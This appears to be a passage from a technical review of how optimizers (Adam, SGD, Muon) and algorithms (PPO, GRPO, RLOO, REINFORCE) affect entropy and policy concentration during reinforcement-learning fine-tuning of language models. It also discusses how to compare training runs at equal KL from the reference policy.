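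Adam adjusts slowly, though, because with β₂ = 0.999, v averages squared gradients over roughly 1,000 updates. If a steady gradient becomes ten times smaller after update 100, Adam's step at update 200 is about 14 percent of its full size, close to the 10 percent for SGD. In a run of a few hundred updates, Adam therefore also takes smaller steps as gradients shrink.

It immediately changes the balance between parameters, giving those with tiny, noisy gradients steps as large as the steps for those with strong, useful gradients. This may do little harm, since a small gradient can mean that the parameter barely affects the output, but many such steps could still add up.

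### Momentum from an earlier policy

With β₁ = 0.9, only a tenth of a gradient's effect is applied in the update that computes it, and about 35 percent is applied ten or more updates later, when the policy has changed. If one batch happened to favor one of two correct answers, momentum would keep pushing the policy toward that answer for a while, even if new samples did not favor it.

When samples are reused, momentum from earlier passes remains after clipping removes a response's contribution to the gradient. Fontana and colleagues show that this momentum can carry the policy beyond the intended clipping region. If the momentum m had already reached the size of a steady gradient, the next three updates would add 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 of a step, or about 2.4 steps in total, despite clipping. Splitting a batch can have the same effect, and it also changes both of Adam's running averages.

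In a long run, though, momentum mostly delays each gradient's effect without adding to it. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a softmax policy trained by natural policy gradient with a KL penalty. When gradients are exact, momentum changes only the speed of training, up to a limit beyond which the policy could overshoot. As in the earlier natural-gradient example, a run that starts at the reference policy passes only through KL-regularized optima, so momentum causes no excess sharpening.

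With sampled gradients and a small learning rate, their formula for the long-run noise around the optimum contains the learning rate, the batch size and the KL weight, but not the momentum coefficient. This implies that momentum does not change the lasting excess KL in their model. The model does not divide by gradient size or reuse samples, so it does not address the clipping problem that Fontana and colleagues describe. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) cautions that the claim that momentum only delays movement holds for a fixed sequence of gradients, whereas in reinforcement learning the delay changes which responses the policy samples next.

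### Replacing AdamW with SGD

Mukherjee and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO to compare all four optimizers on mathematics, and they compared AdamW with SGD on code and on RLVE, a set of synthetic tasks that get harder as the model improves. The table gives average percent accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with test responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

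| Model | Token limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD has a higher average than AdamW in five of the six rows, but the differences are small, and two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have few questions. These two also account for most of the 47.1 for SGD with momentum. SGD and AdamW performed about equally with PPO. SGD was slightly behind AdamW after 500 steps on RLVE, at 63.0 percent against 64.5 percent with a limit of 16,000 tokens. SGD therefore seems roughly as good as AdamW in these settings, which is surprising because it usually trains large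 language models poorly in supervised learning.

On code, SGD's advantage was larger. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B trained with SGD solved an average of 50.5 percent of problems across four benchmarks in one attempt (pass@1) and 61.2 percent in ten (pass@10), compared with 41.8 and 59.6 percent when trained with AdamW. Extra attempts therefore helped the AdamW model more. They would have helped it less if AdamW had collapsed the policy onto one answer per problem, so this result gives no sign that AdamW concentrated the policy more. However, it is weak evidence about variety because Mukherjee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes any model's output less varied.

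Mukherjee and colleagues also compared AdamW's stored momentum with the next gradient, using Qwen3-1.7B at step 50 of training on code. The cosine between the two was 0.997 in supervised training, so they pointed in almost the same direction, but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where they were nearly perpendicular. They suggest that momentum becomes outdated as the policy changes. Noise could produce the same result even if the policy didn't change. If only 0.1 percent of the gradient's squared length came from a consistent direction and the rest were independent noise, the cosine would be about 0.004. To tell these explanations apart, one could compute gradients from two fresh batches sampled from the same policy. If those gradients were also nearly perpendicular, noise would be enough to explain the cosine.

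Their argument against Adam's division by gradient size has a similar gap. They found that √v had a standard deviation about 22 times larger in supervised training than in reinforcement learning, and inferred that reinforcement learning has less need for separate step sizes. But Adam's adjustment depends on the ratios between parameters' gradients, which an absolute standard deviation does not measure. In their own reinforcement learning run, AdamW's effective learning rates still ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across parameters.

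### Sparse parameter changes and unequal steps

SGD changed far fewer parameters than AdamW. In the mathematics run with Qwen3-8B, SGD changed about 0.01 percent of parameters by more than 10⁻⁵, while AdamW changed 8.7 percent. RMSProp changed even more than AdamW, and adding momentum to SGD made little difference. This suggests that dividing updates by gradient size, as AdamW and RMSProp do, spreads the changes across the model. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that this division enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

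A sparse change in parameters can change the policy a lot. If a policy chooses between two equally likely responses, adding 5 to one logit changes a single parameter and raises that response's probability from 50 to 99.3 percent. Many small parameter changes, on the other hand, may cancel out and leave the output almost unchanged. SGD's sparse updates are therefore not evidence that it kept the policy closer to the reference or preserved more variety.

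A difference in entropy between the published SGD and AdamW runs could have come from step size alone. SGD used a learning rate of 0.1, except in the PPO run with Qwen3-1.7B, which used 0.01. AdamW used 10⁻⁶ throughout, but after its per-parameter scaling, most of its effective rates were between 1 and 10. For the same gradient, SGD at 0.1 would therefore take much smaller steps on most parameters. On Qwen3-8B, SGD reached similar final rewards at rates of 0.1 and 1, but 0.01 was too low and training crashed at 10.

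The GRPO runs shared a KL coefficient of 0.001, but they may still have reached different KLs. Mukherjee and colleagues did not report entropy or KL, or match their runs on either, so the study does not show that Adam sharpens a policy more than SGD at equal KL.

### Much stronger momentum

Wang, Shan and colleagues tested the opposite change, increasing momentum far beyond the usual setting. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and AdamW on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, making one update per batch and running three seeds per setting. At step 150, mean accuracy on held-out problems was 44.2 percent without momentum, 44.3 percent with β₁ = 0.9, and 46.1 percent with β₁ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. Larger momentum coefficients also improved accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base, under both AdamW and SGD.

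With a coefficient so close to 1, AdamW's correction weights all past gradients equally, so an update at step 150 gives as much weight to the first batch as to the newest. This setting gained nearly two points, which is evidence that old gradients are not generally harmful, at least when each batch gives one update.

Stronger momentum could still reduce variety. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, equal averaging over 150 steps gives the first gradient a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/150, or about 5.6, and the last gradient 1/150. If the learning rate is small enough that each gradient's size stays nearly constant, the average entropy lost to noise is almost twice that without momentum, because chance differences in the first few batches have so much influence. A KL penalty would gradually undo some of this loss, and the experiments used one with a coefficient of 0.01. But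 the comparison covers only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether stronger momentum made the policy more concentrated.

### New optimizer states and resets

Adam's first update after initialization moves every parameter by almost exactly η when ε is negligible, even if the gradient is pure noise, because m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its size. Later in the run, averaging reduces a typical step on pure noise to about 0.23η. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of a run limits the harm from these early steps.

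Resetting the optimizer causes the same large first step again. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 cleared the optimizer's state whenever the machines that generate responses received new parameters, in order to stabilize asynchronous training. This removes momentum from earlier policies, but it also discards the averaging that reduces noise. For gradients of constant size and random sign, clearing both of Adam's averages every ten updates increases the variance of the accumulated noise by about half. Resets could therefore worsen excess concentration even as they prevent outdated momentum from affecting updates. The ZAYA1 team removed momentum for most of the model's weight matrices during reinforcement learning. They describe this as a practical choice for stability and memory, and did not test it against a controlled alternative.

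Concern about old optimizer states predates reinforcement learning for language models. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier deep reinforcement learning studies in which outdated momentum hindered training, including work on resets by Asadi and colleagues (2023) and on restarting Adam's step count by Ellis and colleagues (2024). The lemma in *CreditFilter* suggests another way that Adam's memory can destabilize a policy. With the usual settings, m adapts within tens of updates, while v takes thousands. If gradients suddenly become ten times larger after a very long steady period, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within twenty updates and are still about 25 percent above normal after a thousand.

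Setting β₁ equal to β₂ would prevent this overshoot. Both averages would then use the same weights, and an average cannot exceed the root mean square of the same numbers, so no step could be larger than η. Such a jump might occur in a language model run when the model starts solving problems that previously gave no reward, and the overshoot would act like a temporary rise in the learning rate.

### Muon

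Some recent projects use Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the momentum matrix into separate directions of change and gives them all about the same strength. If one direction has a strength of 1 and another 0.01, SGD moves a hundred times further along the first, while Muon moves about equally along both. The worry, as with Adam's division, is that the weak direction may be mostly noise. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Fan and colleagues attribute Muon's failures with verifiable rewards to this equalizing.

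Ruan and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks where the reward mostly depends on completing the task. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also credits individual actions, Muon at its higher learning rate raised late-training success from 29 to 55 percent. But its changes to the weight matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's, and when they matched the size of those changes, Muon's advantage in late success disappeared. AdamW could not use a much higher rate, because at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above it lost nearly all its success. Muon thus seems to tolerate larger steps in this setting, but the result concerns stability and task success, and equal changes in weights do not guarantee equal KL.

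A fair comparison also has to tune each optimizer separately. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) does this for GRPO. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model that had used Muon in its earlier training, the chosen learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ with AdamW and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ with Muon. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) reports higher training success with a method that uses Muon, but the method also changes the importance correction and the reward, so the optimizer may not account for all of the gain.

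The optimizer can also affect comparisons between algorithms. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) tests modified versions of PPO on a small transformer with heavy sample reuse. At a learning rate of 0.003 under Adam, the best version's success rate was 19 points higher than ordinary PPO's. This gap was about two thirds as large as the one under an SGD variant that normalizes each gradient. The gap under Adam is uncertain because the best version succeeded in eight of only nine runs and ordinary PPO in seven of ten.

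## Comparisons of PPO-style and REINFORCE-style training

Replacing PPO with REINFORCE or RLOO changes several parts of training at once. PPO's value model, or critic, predicts reward from each point in a response, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. REINFORCE and RLOO give the whole response one advantage and don't need a critic. The critic can affect concentration because, if it predicts too little reward, it acts like the low baselines discussed earlier, which made policies concentrate sooner.

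| | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE and RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critic's prediction | Mean reward of the group | Running average of rewards (REINFORCE) or mean reward of the other responses (RLOO) |
| Importance ratio and clipping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual updates per batch | Several | Several | One |
| Usual place of the KL penalty | Reward | Loss | Reward |
| Usual optimizer | Adam | Adam | Adam |

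*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes how GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. This can change the effective penalty. The learning rate often differs too, because developers tune each algorithm separately or raise the rate when they make fewer updates. If PPO loses more entropy than RLOO, any of these differences could be the cause. Both algorithms usually use Adam, so the comparisons provide no evidence about the optimizer's effect.

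### A formula for the change in entropy

Entropy can fall under every algorithm in the table. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues derive how one policy-gradient update changes the entropy of a next-token distribution. To first order in the learning rate α, the expected change is

ΔH ≈ −α E[A(a) L(a′) u(a)·u(a′)]

Here a and a′ are tokens drawn independently from the current policy, A is the advantage, and u is the gradient of a token's log-probability. L is a token's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability, so likely tokens have a positive L and rare ones a negative L. The product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much an update that raises one token's probability also raises the other's. If different tokens don't interact in this way and all the gradients have similar lengths, the formula simplifies to

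ΔH ∝ −E[π(a) A(a) L(a)]

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens receive more than the average reward, and rises when rare tokens do. In the earlier example, where the responses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and one logit each, the formula gives an entropy change of −0.076α if a check accepts the first two responses, and +0.038α if it accepts only the second.

This loss of entropy is not necessarily excessive. When the check accepts the first two responses, the KL-regularized optimum with 90 percent accuracy also has less entropy than the reference (0.733 nats compared with 0.940). The formula, like the earlier first-order analysis by Wang, Xie and colleagues, leaves out the sampling noise that concentrated the policy in the two-response example.

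Petrenko and colleagues use the formula to explain why strictly on-policy RLOO can lose entropy, and they attribute the larger drop in entropy under PPO to repeated updates with the same advantages. The formula covers a single update with fresh samples, so their claim about PPO rests on their experiments.

### What clipping guarantees

Petrenko and colleagues also prove a bound on how far entropy can change while PPO trains on one batch. If the clip range runs from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high, then

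(1 − ε_low) H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) H_old

The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL. Because KL is never negative, the new policy's entropy cannot exceed its cross-entropy with the old policy. If no token's probability has risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε_high, that cross-entropy is at most 1 + ε_high times the old entropy. Exchanging the two policies gives the lower bound.

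The proof assumes that every token's ratio stays within the range, but clipping doesn't prevent the first overshoot on a batch and doesn't apply to tokens outside the sample. In the two-response example, one step of size 2 raises the sampled response's probability from 50 to 88 percent. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.365, below the bound of 0.554 for ε_low = 0.2.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound permits a large loss of entropy over several batches. A 20 percent fall on each of ten batches would remove 89 percent of the original amount. The bound is therefore weak evidence that clipping protects variety over a whole run.

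### Rounding errors in the ratio

PPO and GRPO have another possible source of entropy loss that RLOO avoids. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the importance ratio. For a token with a probability of 1 percent, neighboring log-probabilities in this format are 1/32 apart, so rounding the old and new values can change the ratio by about 3 percent.

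Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the probability ratio slightly too high on average, because the exponential function turns symmetric errors into asymmetric ones. In their DAPO runs, more tokens reached the upper clip limit and fewer the lower one. Both changes disadvantage rare tokens, so entropy falls. By their formula, the average bias for a token with 1 percent probability is about 0.008 percent, so the larger errors in individual ratios may matter more. Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1 percent of tokens.

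RLOO showed no measurable effect because it computes no ratio. Someone comparing PPO with RLOO in unpatched software could therefore mistake a rounding effect for an effect of sample reuse. The reversal from collapse to rising entropy mentioned earlier came from combining full-precision log-probabilities with training in float16, a 16-bit format with smaller rounding errors. Float16 also brings the probabilities used in training closer to those used in generation, which can affect RLOO too.

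### Entropy on AppWorld and AIME

In the experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, the comparison between RLOO and LOOP is more informative than the one between RLOO and GRPO. LOOP uses the same leave-one-out advantages as RLOO, but adds importance ratios and clipping and makes two passes over each batch in smaller mini-batches. None of the three algorithms has a critic, and all used AdamW with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A difference between RLOO and LOOP therefore cannot come from the critic, the advantage formula, the optimizer or the nominal learning rate.

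Qwen3 models were trained with verifiable rewards on either 90 AppWorld tasks or 563 competition mathematics problems, with three seeds per setting. The table shows how much entropy per token had changed at the best checkpoint.

| Model and task | RLOO | LOOP | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | +4% | −53% | −64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | −36% | −60% | −57% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | −29% | not reported | −47% |
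| Qwen3-32B, AIME | +28% | not reported | +40% |

RLOO retained more entropy in three of the four settings, though it still lost over a third on AppWorld with the larger model. GRPO had lost nearly 90 percent by the end of training.

LOOP makes more updates per batch at the same learning rate, so its policy can move further by any given iteration. That alone does not explain why LOOP did worse than RLOO on AppWorld. On the harder test tasks, LOOP succeeded 19 percent of the time and RLOO 32 percent with the 8-billion-parameter model, and 45 and 61 percent with the 32-billion-parameter model. If LOOP had only made the same policy changes faster, its best checkpoint should have been about as good as RLOO's.

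Lower entropy together with lower success is consistent with excess sharpening. But these are success rates on new tasks, and with only 90 training tasks, LOOP may have earned as much training reward as RLOO while generalizing less well. Petrenko and colleagues do not report KL, so the amount of drift is unknown. The differences on AIME were small. On the 2024 problems, the smaller model scored 47 percent with RLOO and 45 percent with GRPO.

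Entropy seems to explain only part of RLOO's better performance. When Petrenko and colleagues gave GRPO an adaptive entropy bonus on AppWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 6 percent of its entropy. Its success rate on the harder tasks rose from 21 to 26 percent, still below the 32 percent reached with RLOO. With the larger model, the bonus raised entropy above its initial level, but the success rate rose only from 46 to 49 percent, compared with 61 percent for RLOO. Old samples, or the rule that corrects for them, may have reduced success in ways unrelated to entropy.

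The result reversed with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. On AppWorld, its entropy collapsed rapidly under RLOO but not under LOOP or GRPO. This model solved nearly 40 percent of the ordinary test tasks before training, compared with under 10 percent for the Qwen3 models. The first-order formula offers a partial explanation, because a model that already favors good actions should lose entropy as training reinforces them. But the same effect should have applied under LOOP, which trained the same model on the same tasks. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the base model strongly influences entropy whatever the algorithm, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

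### An RLHF comparison with learned rewards

In *Back to Basics*, which predates these experiments, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for replacing PPO. They used rewards learned from human preferences to train 7-billion-parameter models to summarize posts and hold helpful and harmless conversations. They argued that PPO's safeguards address a problem RLHF rarely has. A model that has already learned from good examples puts about 60 percent of its probability on one token at most steps, so its gradients should be less noisy than those of a policy trained from scratch.

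The experiments removed PPO's parts in stages. The "vanilla" policy gradient has no importance ratio or clipping. It does not use the critic to predict later reward, but still uses it as a baseline and gives each token its own advantage. REINFORCE replaces the critic with a running average of rewards and treats the whole response as one action. RLOO adds more samples per prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response, and the average length of the Llama model's responses.

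| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length in tokens, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The second and third rows differ by at most three points, so removing the critic from the baseline changed little. Turning off clipping did not reduce PPO's training reward, and clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average. Reward fell as PPO relied more on the critic's predictions of later reward, so bias in those predictions probably explains more of PPO's deficit than clipping does. RLOO outperformed REINFORCE but used four times as many responses per prompt.

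All the algorithms used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and two updates per batch, so neither setting can explain the differences between them. Because of the second update, REINFORCE was not strictly on-policy. The experiment also did not test whether fewer updates preserve variety.

Ahmadian and colleagues measured diversity as the number of distinct words or two-word sequences divided by the total. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO scored highest for single words, at 0.34, and RLOO scored 0.10. Length accounts for much of this gap, because longer texts repeat common words. Multiplying the scores by average length gives an estimate of about 5,600 distinct words in a thousand PPO responses and 6,100 in a thousand RLOO responses. The evaluation used greedy decoding by default, which always picks the most likely token. Scores from greedy responses reflect variety across prompts and provide almost no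 information about how many different responses the policy would give to the same prompt.

The test of the KL penalty compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy only on the best-scoring sampled response. At β = 0.1, both reached the same KL and RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward and also drifted further from the reference. These results show that the choice of samples can affect the trade-off between reward and KL. Ahmadian and colleagues did not run this test with PPO, so it doesn't show how PPO affects that trade-off. They also did not measure entropy at these values of β.

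Spangher and colleagues list REINFORCE and GRPO, but not PPO, among the consistently strongest of their seventeen methods. This ranking, too, is based on performance, not variety.

### REINFORCE variants with verifiable rewards

Some methods called REINFORCE still use clipping. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a method they call Reinforce, which has no critic or baseline but keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. Its average accuracy was higher than PPO's with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (53.9 versus 52.5 percent) but lower with Llama-3.2-3B (24.2 versus 26.9 percent). GRPO was more accurate than both, averaging 56.3 percent with the Qwen model and 28.4 percent with the Llama model.

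Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's improvement over Reinforce to prompts for which every sampled response was wrong. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, Reinforce lowers the probability of all those responses, while GRPO gives them zero advantage, so they don't contribute to the policy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Comparing only the two full algorithms would not have revealed this cause, which is unrelated to clipping or the number of updates.

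Entropy also depended on which samples were used for training. RAFT, which trains only on correct responses and so learns nothing from wrong ones, improved quickly at first, but its entropy fell rapidly and GRPO eventually performed better. RAFT can favor one correct response by chance, much as REINFORCE without a baseline raised the probability of whichever correct answer it sampled in the two-response example.

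They then modified Reinforce to discard prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. This version matched GRPO's final accuracy with better KL efficiency, meaning it drifted less from the reference model for the accuracy it reached. For plain Reinforce, dropping the all-correct prompts removes updates that can change the policy only by chance. But GRPO already ignores both kinds of prompt, so the filter alone does not explain an advantage over it.

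Xiong and colleagues also disagree with Ahmadian and colleagues about clipping. Compared with plain RAFT, adding importance ratios alone reduced accuracy, while adding both importance ratios and clipping increased it. They suggest that clipping matters because the few ratios it affects can be very far from 1. The two studies use different rewards, models and training methods, so both findings may be correct in their own settings.

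### GRPO with one update per batch

A closer control for sample reuse is to run GRPO with one update per batch. Clipping then never applies, and *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) omits it from the gradient in this case. The method becomes REINFORCE with a group baseline and advantages divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ordinary GRPO computes advantages the same way, so if the learning rate is also fixed, the two versions differ mainly in sample reuse and the correction for it.

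*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a strictly on-policy version that used a higher learning rate. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using batches of 32 prompts with 8 responses each. Ordinary GRPO split each batch into eight updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the on-policy version made one update per batch at 2.83 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy followed almost the same curve in both runs, starting near 0.25, dropping sharply within 50 steps and then approaching zero.

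Despite equal entropy, the strictly on-policy version reached an average accuracy of 50.1 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 45.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. Its pass@32 was also higher by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the four benchmarks where Xu and colleagues measured it. The accuracy gain is somewhat uncertain because another table in their study lists ordinary GRPO's scores from the main table under the strictly on-policy run. This is probably a labeling error, since the text matches the main table. With Qwen3-4B, the gain was similar, from 44.8 to 50.1 percent. In the Llama runs by Jin and colleagues, lower entropy coincided with higher pass@64 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

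Xu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by √8, about 2.83, for the run that made one update per batch instead of eight, to keep the noise comparable. Eight steps in random directions cover about √8 times the distance of one, so if gradients were pure noise, both runs would move equally far on each batch. If gradients pointed consistently in one direction, the eight-update run would move nearly three times as far. The single-update run therefore probably moved no further than the eight-update run, yet it lost as much entropy. Its higher learning rate may have reduced entropy by about as much as avoiding old samples preserved.

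Other experiments make this explanation plausible. With the same base model, Jin and colleagues' single-update run kept much more entropy than their runs with reuse. Each of its updates used 4,096 responses, sixteen times as many as in Xu and colleagues' run, so its gradients should have been less noisy. The Skywork control with 16 prompts per batch used 256 responses per update, as Xu and colleagues did, but a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It did not collapse early, though it used a different model. Repeating Xu and colleagues' single-update run at 10⁻⁶, for long enough to reach the same reward, would show how much of its entropy loss came from the higher learning rate.

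## Comparisons at equal KL and the choice of checkpoint

Most of the experiments so far compare policies after equal numbers of steps, or at whichever checkpoint scored best. A test for excess sharpening has to compare them at equal KL from the reference policy. An experimenter trains the same model with two settings, such as two learning rates, and saves checkpoints throughout both runs. They then sample responses from every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts and measure reward, entropy and KL. Plotting entropy against KL gives one curve per run. If the curves coincide, the setting changed only the speed of training. If one curve is lower, that setting left the policy more concentrated at equal KL, and a plot of reward against KL shows whether its reward was also higher.

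### Details that can spoil the comparison

Two runs can be compared at equal KL only over the range of KL that their curves share. A run with ten times the learning rate may pass the slower run's final KL before its first checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint each time KL rises by a fixed amount avoids this. The slower run may also need many more steps to reach the KL values being compared.

To compare runs at equal KL, an experimenter has to measure KL from the reference policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy from the old policy, which the training software keeps updating. KL from the old policy can stay tiny no matter how far the model moves from its starting point. The same paper distinguishes the entropy of tokens and whole responses from the entropy of final answers. A policy that words its solutions in many ways but always reaches the same answer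 has zero final-answer entropy.

Differences between generation and training software can also distort the KL estimate. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO with one update per batch, so the clip range should not have affected the results. But because of the software mismatch described earlier, reward over the last five steps was 0.196 with a clip range of 0.2 and 0.514 with a range of 0.6. A KL estimate that takes one policy's probabilities from each system would include this mismatch. It is safer to score both policies with the same software, on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.

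The choice of prompts matters because entropy depends heavily on the task. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy fell continuously during RLHF and was notably higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, code and logic. Suppose a policy has an entropy of 1.0 nat per token on writing prompts and 0.3 on mathematics prompts. Cutting the share of writing prompts from 50 to 30 percent, with mathematics making up the rest, would lower the average from 0.65 to 0.51 without any change in the policy.

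Measuring solved and unsolved problems separately also helps. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for comparing only the base model with the final checkpoint, and tracks diversity throughout training. Its policies, trained with verifiable rewards, lost diversity on average across all questions and had even less on questions they had not solved. The paper argues that concentration on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. If a policy loses diversity on a question it still cannot solve, the loss has not increased its reward on that question, so unsolved questions are a good place to look for excess concentration. These runs were fully on-policy, so old samples did not cause the loss.

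Comparisons require several seeds, with each run counted as one result. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent because they share sampling noise. One can measure each run's entropy at a few fixed values of KL and compare the entropies across seeds.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), like Dymetman, derives the KL-regularized optimum as the policy with the least KL for a required reward. For short responses, an experimenter can estimate the curve of this optimum by sampling responses from the reference policy, weighting each by exp(r/β), and taking weighted averages, written E below. Z is the plain average of the unnormalized weights.

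KL = E[r]/β − log Z

Entropy then follows from the identity given earlier. Repeating this for several values of β gives the reward, KL and entropy that perfect training would produce. The method needs roughly exp(KL) samples per prompt, or about 20 at a KL of 3 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. It is therefore practical only near the start of training or when responses are short.

### How final checkpoints can reverse the result

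The earlier four-response example, with a check that accepts the first two responses, shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. One run passes only through KL-regularized optima and continues until it reaches 99 percent accuracy. The other follows the plain gradient, which concentrates the policy too much, but stops at 90 percent accuracy.

| Checkpoints compared | Optimum run: accuracy, KL, entropy | Plain-gradient run: accuracy, KL, entropy | More varied policy |
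|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 99%, 0.181, 0.436 | 90%, 0.046, 0.646 | Plain gradient |
| Equal KL | 91%, 0.046, 0.706 | 90%, 0.046, 0.646 | Optimum |

At equal KL, the plain gradient has less entropy and slightly lower accuracy. It appears to preserve variety better at the final checkpoints, but that comparison mostly reflects how far each run went.

In real experiments, this bias will often exaggerate the harm from a high learning rate or repeated updates, because those settings usually move the policy further in the same number of steps. It can also hide harm, because a run that concentrates the policy too much may stall early and end with more entropy than a better run that kept learning.

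### ReCo and the meaning of its KL

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, come close to claiming a difference in entropy at equal KL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, once with GRPO and once with ReCo, a modified version of GRPO. Both runs used AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and four updates per batch. ReCo changes the objective but not the optimizer, learning rate or sample reuse.

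One of ReCo's changes reduces the weight of responses that the policy already produces often. The weight is 1/(Gp̄), where G is the number of responses per prompt and p̄ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The other change replaces the usual importance ratio, p/p_old, with p(1 − p)/[p_old(1 − p_old)]. If a token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, GRPO's ratio is 1.13 and ReCo's is 0.56, so ReCo pushes less on a token that is becoming nearly certain.

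| Step | ReCo entropy | GRPO entropy | ReCo entropy / GRPO entropy | ReCo KL, millionths | GRPO KL, millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.197 | 0.157 | 1.3 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| 300 | 0.162 | 0.084 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| 580 | 0.164 | 0.041 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 32.0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that ReCo limits entropy collapse without changing the policy more than GRPO does. They don't state which two policies their KL compares, but it is very unlikely to measure distance from the starting model. That distance should start at zero and grow during training, but the reported values start above zero and show no trend. They are also far too small to be that distance. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a KL of 0.000032 at one position allows entropy there to change by at most about 0.07 nats, while GRPO's average entropy fell by 0.56.

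The values could be KL between the policies before and after the updates on a single batch. With four updates per batch, this KL would be above zero from the first step. This reading would also explain why Park and colleagues report absolute values, since a simple estimate of KL from samples can be negative. Çağatan and Akgün avoid the ambiguity by plotting the two kinds of KL separately. If this reading is right, the ReCo results show updates of similar size, but the two final policies may be at very different distances from the starting model.

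Park and colleagues already have much of the data needed for a comparison at equal KL. They computed how likely the starting model was to produce the correct responses sampled from each trained policy, and found that GRPO's correct responses had shifted toward those the starting model already favored. Scoring all responses, not just the correct ones, under both the starting model and the trained policy would give the missing KL.

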